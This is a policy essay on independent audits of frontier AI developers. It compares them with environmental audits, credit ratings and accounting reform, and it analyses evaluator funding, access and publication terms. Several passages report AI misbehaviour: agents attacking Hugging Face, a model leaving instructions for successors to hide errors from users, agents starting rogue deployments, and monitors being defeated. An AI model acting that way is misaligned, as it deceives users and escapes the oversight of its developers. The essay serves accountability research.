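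The re-checks would be harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a sample from the same chimney about ten days later. A second auditor could similarly repeat a test of how many software flaws a model finds. But a judgement such as "this model has not reached CB-2" depends on expert opinion. If the auditor and the re-checker disagree about it, nobody can be certain who is right, and a bonus for agreement would reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker will think.

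Random assignment would also work less well in such a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer thoroughly. A lottery might assign security specialists to a developer whose main risk is biological. Each new auditor would need months to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive, so three years might suit AI better than one.

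Finally, Gujarat's regulator punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. An American AI developer faces no comparable penalty for a bad audit report, so more honest audits might inform the public without making the developer change much.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between these dates to study the effect of the switch. It compares both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

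While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was only about 20% of a rating category, but it lowered a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

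This is good evidence that borrowers gained influence when they started to pay. However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the higher ratings as better informed. After the agencies began charging borrowers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Borrowers may tell an agency more when they are paying it, or the agency may be able to afford more analysts, or both. An AI developer might likewise show more to an auditor it has hired, so a ban on developers paying auditors could reduce what auditors learn unless it came with a right of access.

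The rating agencies' worst failure came later, with securities backed by home loans. The banks that assembled these securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the agency whose opinion they liked best. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

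Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the staff who monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the staff who had rated them and were closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Some staff at the agency apparently understood the risk better than its published ratings suggested.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. The settlements came seven years or more after the crash, and both agencies still dominate the market and charge borrowers. An executive deciding in 2006 whether to rate strictly could reasonably have expected to be in another job by the time any penalty came.

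The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the fees borrowers pay for ratings by pointing out that lower-rated mortgage securities still defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. This supports the ratings as a ranking, but every rating can be too high even if the order is right. Whether an AI model crosses a danger threshold depends on its absolute level of danger. An auditor that correctly ranked three models by danger, but told the public that all three were below the threshold when one was above it, would have failed at the most important part of its job.

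Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings are inflated when borrowers shop for them, but doubts that ending borrowers' payments would be enough to prevent this. Investors can also want flattering ratings, since a downgrade reduces the value of bonds they already own. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that this conflict can bias ratings too, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. AI customers could have a similar conflict. A bank that has built its fraud detection on one model would not welcome a report that forced the developer to withdraw that model.

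### Enron and the reforms that followed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's deals, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

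Enron had hidden huge debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 85,000 staff had to find work elsewhere. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Andersen as a whole stood to lose everything if it lost its reputation, and Enron's fees were less than 1% of its revenue, so strictness should have been the obvious choice. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, spent most of his time on Enron, and his career depended on keeping it happy. If the firm lost its reputation, he would bear only a small part of the damage. The same comparison of gains and losses therefore has to be made for the people who make the decision as well as for the organisation.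 A firm that audits twenty AI developers could still have a team leader whose bonus depends on one of them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partners in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. Both rules reduce what an auditor can lose by being strict. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The company still pays, but the executives who prepared the accounts no longer choose who checks them. Under the White House Accord, board committees will receive auditors' reports, but none of the accord's four layers makes the committees responsible for hiring the auditor.

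Three former heads of the SEC wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest American firms fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose riskier audits, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, so most audits are probably better than these figures suggest. Still, 20% is a high rate for the best-resourced firms after two decades of inspections.

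There is also evidence that inspection makes auditors more candid. In a 2016 paper, the accounting professor Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments blocked inspection. He reported that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

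Inspectors can be compromised as well. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired staff from the PCAOB and used their confidential information to learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect. It then improved the paperwork for some of those audits, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI auditor that knew which of its tests someone would repeat could do the same, so the people who repeat the tests need restrictions on future jobs as much as auditors do.

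### Whether reputation is enough

Some economists think auditors need less supervision because they would lose business if their reputation were damaged. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms have the strongest reason to be honest, since a scandal at one client could lose them fees from many others. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence in Gujarat that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Andersen's collapse shows that a scandal can ruin an audit firm, but also that fear of ruin does not always keep auditors honest.

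An auditor's reputation depends on readers eventually learning whether its judgements were right. A company that overstates its profits usually runs out of money, which exposes the mistake of an auditor who approved its accounts. Catastrophes are too rare to expose lenient judgements about biological weapons this way. Readers also need to see enough of the auditor's work to judge it, which is difficult when the developer can redact the report.

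An auditor can be known among readers for strictness and among developers for leniency. If developers hire the auditors, a reputation for leniency may bring in more work. CNBC (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, who fears that evaluators without government oversight will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the developers' favour. Fathom promotes state licensing of verifiers and helped draft the federal bill on it, so Freedman has a stake in this argument.

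### How AI evaluators get their money

METR, which refuses developers' fees, relies on donations from foundations and individuals, money from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

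METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an undated forum post, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works for a frontier developer.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because evaluators need a sustainable business. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated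 public mission.

OpenAI offers outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, regardless of their findings. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic defended this as necessary because the work was urgent, but said in a blog post reported by CNBC that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Purely commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about thirty this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

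A fee that doesn't depend on the result is better than one that does, but most of F remains because the developer can still hire someone else next time. Accenture already does business with another part of Anthropic, which resembles the situation Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to prevent.

METR's published work, such as its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, gives some reason to think that refusing fees helps evaluators be candid. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research described new weaknesses they had found during three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. However, nobody has compared paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model, and outsiders cannot count the findings that either kind left out.

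### Dependence without a fee

METR's donors could fund it for years, but they cannot give it access to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI disliked a report, it could decline to show METR its next model. Some donors would then have less reason to give, so METR could eventually lose money as well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need independence "financially and otherwise", and asked whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report.

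Developers also control how easily evaluators can talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees this autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious, so evaluators that depend on their goodwill may learn less.

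Developers also support METR by letting it use their models for free. If a developer withdrew this access, METR would have to spend donations on it or run fewer tests. A rule giving every accredited auditor the same allowance would remove this pressure, because a developer could not reduce one auditor's share to punish it.

Owning shares in a developer can discourage individual auditors from being candid, even when their organisation has no financial interest in it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and often cannot sell their shares for some time. A former employee with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by reporting a flaw that reduced the share price by 5%.

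Future jobs are harder to deal with because an evaluator may not know today where they will apply next year. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with frontier developers for staff, and that the developers' rapidly rising pay limits its recruitment. A talented evaluator may therefore always have the option of earning much more at the company they are examining. A waiting period before taking such a job would help, but a long unpaid one might discourage people from becoming auditors. Paying auditors during the waiting period would be fairer, though somebody would have to fund it.

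### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. When they wrote, contributing 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would have cost a leading company roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with what large American companies pay for financial audits. If six developers paid $30 million each, the fund would have $180 million a year, enough for many AAL-2 audits and several of the more demanding ones.

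An independent non-profit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, replace any assessor who has worked with the same company for a fixed period, and give assessors a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

Here is how this plan compares with the other main options:

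| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers together | Developers may influence the fund or leave it |
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified auditors | The developer or a fund | There are few auditors, and the match may be poor |
| Public funding | A government body | Taxpayers | Political pressure and slow hiring |
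| Philanthropy | The auditor, if the developer agrees | Donors | The developer can refuse, and donations can stop |

Koivula and Tlaie's plan improves auditors' incentives because a single developer could no longer drop an auditor for being strict. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that supplies a sixth of the money can threaten to stop paying. The fund might then quietly avoid auditors who upset its members. Congress could prevent this by making contributions compulsory, as it did for the PCAOB, and by keeping developers off the committee that chooses auditors. Developers could still advise on what technical skills an audit requires.

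The fund could choose auditors by lottery when several are suitable and by expertise otherwise. This would keep much of the benefit of random assignment without assigning a security team to work that needs a biologist. The fund would also need money to have a second team repeat selected tests. If it spent 20% of the $180 million on this, it would still have $144 million for the audits.

Public funding removes the developers' financial influence but makes auditors dependent on politicians. A government that wants its country's companies to win might not want to hear that their best model is dangerous, or it might want a harsh report on a company it dislikes. Philanthropy can avoid both problems and has already paid for much of the independent work in this field, but Koivula and Tlaie think it is too unpredictable and too small to support regular audits of every developer. Many people who fund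 AI safety are worried about catastrophe, so developers may also suspect donor-funded evaluators of looking for bad news. Evaluators would answer that suspicion better by publishing their methods and having someone else repeat the tests than by restating their independence.

The companies that have promised to hire auditors by 31 December can improve the auditor's incentives without waiting for a fund or a law. A developer could pay three years' fees in advance, promise to publish its reason if it dismisses the auditor, and let its independent directors choose the auditor. It could also let the auditor hire a competing auditor to repeat a fifth of its tests. The contract would have to rule out renewal, because the prospect of renewal would give the auditor a reason to be more lenient in the third year.

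## What auditors have been allowed to see and publish

Even an independent auditor can fail if the developer withholds important records or controls what the auditor may publish. In 2026 outside evaluators examined several frontier developers on very different terms:

| Engagement | People and time | Models and records | Employees | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Four weeks, February to March | Best internal models and their raw reasoning; unpublished information on how companies use and monitor AI | Staff at each company worked with METR | METR designed the study | No company veto, but companies could redact or withdraw |
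| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Three researchers, six days on site | More material than they could read themselves | At least one OpenAI contact | One incident | A public report in August |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Two researchers, three weeks, July to August | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | One monitoring system | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |
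| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Code, data and training records for agreed models | Approved staff | Four agreed claims | Two reports that OpenAI can redact |
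| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and test results | Approved staff | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

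METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and sent comments, but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had given companies that right.

METR also described the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR told readers only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR said it was less likely to contest a redaction because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that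 had little bearing on its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out claims that can't be defended is ordinary care. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a government that wants to know which developer monitors its agents worst can't find out. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure could also make the industry look safer than it is, since a company with bad results has more reason to leave. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began and withdrew.

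### Two investigations at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

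Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's conclusion that this was not a complete study seems fair. The investigators admitted the weakness, so readers can allow for it, though they can't tell what three people with two months would have found.

The METR and Redwood researchers who found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents also worked under restrictions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary.

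OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of the weaknesses private, but the rule that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions is harder to justify. Readers who don't know that a company removed something can't ask why, and they may take the summary as complete. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. A contract for such a test could include a return visit of a few days, which would cost little and let the evaluators publish whether the fixes worked.

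### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, responded on 12 September that giving them "employee-like access" was "a great idea" and pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither had yet settled what an evaluator could read or publish.

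Negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. On 14 October METR made its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wrote that month that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools.

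Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture (the design of a model's neural network). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of models defying their developers.

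Anthropic had a veto over METR's findings when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but has since given it up. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, though METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the redactions.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

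1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. Those in the top tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. So the specialists best placed to challenge Anthropic's judgements on these weapons need its permission to publish their findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. It would make sense to give specialists the right to publish from the start, since they can work with limited access, but their reviews have little public value if the company can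 suppress the conclusions.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank regulators assign whole teams of examiners and rotate them.

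METR also has an advantage over American bank examiners, because it can warn the public. The examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, which METR lacks with Anthropic, but the law keeps their reports confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and depositors knew about none of them. METR may need to warn the public, because no American regulator could act on a confidential warning about Anthropic as the Federal Reserve can with a bank.

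### OpenAI's protocols

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

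Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did plan it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions during training telling its future versions to hide errors from users.

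METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second, broader METR study of its monitoring, but the two organisations have not settled the study's scope.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. The two organisations plan another study in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include a look at how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct faults.

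METR's October requests show how much the two companies' terms differ:

| METR's request | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can interview approved employees and must keep a record of formal conversations |
| Access like an employee's to code and infrastructure | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without model architecture | Apollo gets relevant code and data; METR gets samples from one training run |
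| Timely publication | METR needs no approval | Assessors can publish, with a period for OpenAI to respond to problems |
| Openness about limits and redactions | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR also wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement covers less than that. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Anthropic's agreement covers incidents.

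Apollo audits only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible. It has promised not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable, but Apollo may be unable to tell whether it has kept this promise. If OpenAI says that releasing a file would endanger security, somebody else has to read the file to check. A third organisation that both sides trust could do this, much as judges sometimes read disputed documents in private.

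OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a safety test after seeing an early result. If Apollo can find the cancelled test in the logs, it can publish. If the logs are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

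The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken accounts, since one employee can easily misunderstand a decision. But it also gives the company control over testimony that can't be confirmed from documents, and such testimony may be the only evidence of pressure on staff. Apollo could reduce this problem by asking several employees the same question and reporting how many of its attestation requests OpenAI refused.

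OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Redaction has a weaker effect than withholding, because Apollo will have seen the evidence and could still reach a judgement, but readers would have to trust that judgement. Each of Apollo's two reports will also list the questions Apollo could not assess.

The protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, which normally restrict later work for the company or a competitor. Conflicts can also involve a whole organisation. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is reassuring, but readers of an assessment should know about such talks.

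OpenAI also has a procedure for resolving disputes, but no assessor can compel the company to provide a record. If OpenAI refuses, the most an assessor can do is tell the public.

### Employees who talked to evaluators

This autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days after signing the White House Accord. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

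The researchers dispute this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of their account. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI technical error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his two co-authors, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers.

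Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence which of these accounts is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing the information concerned. After the dismissals, a list of approved employees at least gives the people on it clear permission to talk. But it discourages everyone else from talking, including staff who noticed a problem the approved employees missed. A written rule protecting any employee who answers an assessor's question in good faith would help both sides.

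### Apollo's complaint

Many AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

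The three dismissed researchers also regarded the agreements as a retreat. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access, and that he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate after Altman's public commitment. According to thezvi, an embedded evaluator's main job is to test whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and none of the four projects does this.

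OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is probably true of the material each agreement covers, but Apollo, unlike an employee, needs new permission to follow a problem into a project outside its scope.

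In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Apollo had already said the terms fell short of what it expects of a credible assessment from inside a company. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

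Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

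The statements are partly compatible. The largest training run may contain an enormous amount of evidence but still be only one part of one model's training. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo had reached a firm limit on its access or could have negotiated for more. A public list of requests, with the date and outcome of each, would settle this without revealing the records' contents.

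Apollo's complaint shows that an assessor can criticise OpenAI while still working there. It will be clearer whether the criticism harmed Apollo when OpenAI decides on Apollo's access for the rest of the pilot.

### The reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious people, and that other information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access to a model is also someone a spy could bribe or hack.

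However, evaluators can protect information too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes controls such as approved devices, secure login methods and limits on which models' transcripts each researcher can read. A developer that doubts these controls can require evaluators to work on its own machines, as OpenAI did in the monitoring test. In December EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for foreign states. Security is therefore a stronger reason to control how evaluators read a document than to forbid them to read it.

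Trade secrets are harder to handle because competitors can benefit from them even if nobody steals a file. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who learns a better training method at one company cannot forget it when visiting the other. Separate teams and waiting periods would reduce the risk, though both are hard to arrange in such a small field. The secret may also be the evidence an auditor needs. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether AI or extra computing power sped up a company's research has to see how much computing power the company used.

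Customer data deserve stronger protection, because customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations. An auditor hardly needs these data to judge whether a model can design a weapon, but they matter more for checking a claim that nobody has misused the model in practice. To let the auditor check such a claim, a developer could provide transcripts with names removed and counts of suspicious requests, or let software search the data and return only totals.

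A company that shares legal advice with outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court, which is a real concern for OpenAI while California is suing it. But a company could also hide an embarrassing safety review by having its lawyers commission it and then calling it privileged. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a lawyer-commissioned report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned it for business reasons anyway. AI auditors should at least be able to list the reviews that a developer withholds as privileged.

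### When a limit rules out a conclusion

Under International Standard on Auditing 705, a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion and identifies the gap if the possible effects are important but limited. If the possible effects are both important and widespread, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. AI evaluators could use the same distinction, judging how much a gap matters by the breadth of the developer's claim.

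Auditors can still reach a conclusion under some limits on what they see or publish. If Anthropic redacts the number of chips it used, METR can still judge a claim that depends on that number, because METR has seen it. An auditor that cannot see a model's architecture can still test the model's answers. Architecture may matter more for Apollo's fourth claim, about detecting a model's reasoning, because it affects how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Delaying publication to repair a safeguard is also acceptable if the contract sets a final date.

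A narrow scope is more serious when the claim is broad. Suppose METR reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from one training run and finds no attempt at sabotage. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt that METR could recognise, the chance of seeing none would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

METR could therefore be fairly confident that the rate in that run was below one in 1,000. It would learn almost nothing about other runs, or about what the finished model did when employees used it. If OpenAI selected the transcripts instead, METR could not be confident even about that run.

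Apollo faces this problem with its third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim covers every model in use at OpenAI over the relevant period, so material from one part of one model's training cannot establish it. Apollo could assess the first claim for that part of training alone, if it stated that limit clearly. OpenAI has planned the work in two stages, so Apollo may still get the records it needs for the third claim.

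Narrow access can still be enough to prove a claim false. One clear attempt at subversion in the records would refute the third claim, even if Apollo had seen only a small fraction of them. If a narrow assessment found no such attempt, a developer could fairly report that result, but not as proof that none occurred.

Restricted interviews limit what an auditor can conclude. An auditor can use logs alone to check whether OpenAI ran a required test, but it cannot reliably conclude that staff feel free to object to a release if OpenAI chose all the interviewees. An anonymous survey of all the safety staff would be a partial substitute for unrestricted interviews if the auditor ran it and OpenAI could not see individual answers.

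In the United States, the SEC generally will not accept a listed company's accounts if its financial auditor has declined to give an opinion on them, so the company has a strong reason to avoid such a refusal. AI developers face no such consequence. Under the White House Accord, a company could tell the public that it had hired an auditor and keep releasing models even if the auditor reported that it had seen too little to judge.

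## Whether the claims are precise enough to verify

Even an auditor with access to all of a developer's records still needs to know what would make a claim false. This is especially unclear for claims about loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them, who then cannot stop them.

### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks plans to audit such claims are premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

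The measurements behind the claims are also weak. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Even a sound measurement could soon become outdated, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become far more dangerous. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer reported its alignment scores correctly without helping readers judge how dangerous the system is.

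Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. Investigators would form hypotheses about a risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. They would publish as much of their data as possible so that readers could reach their own conclusions. Competitors could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to developers.

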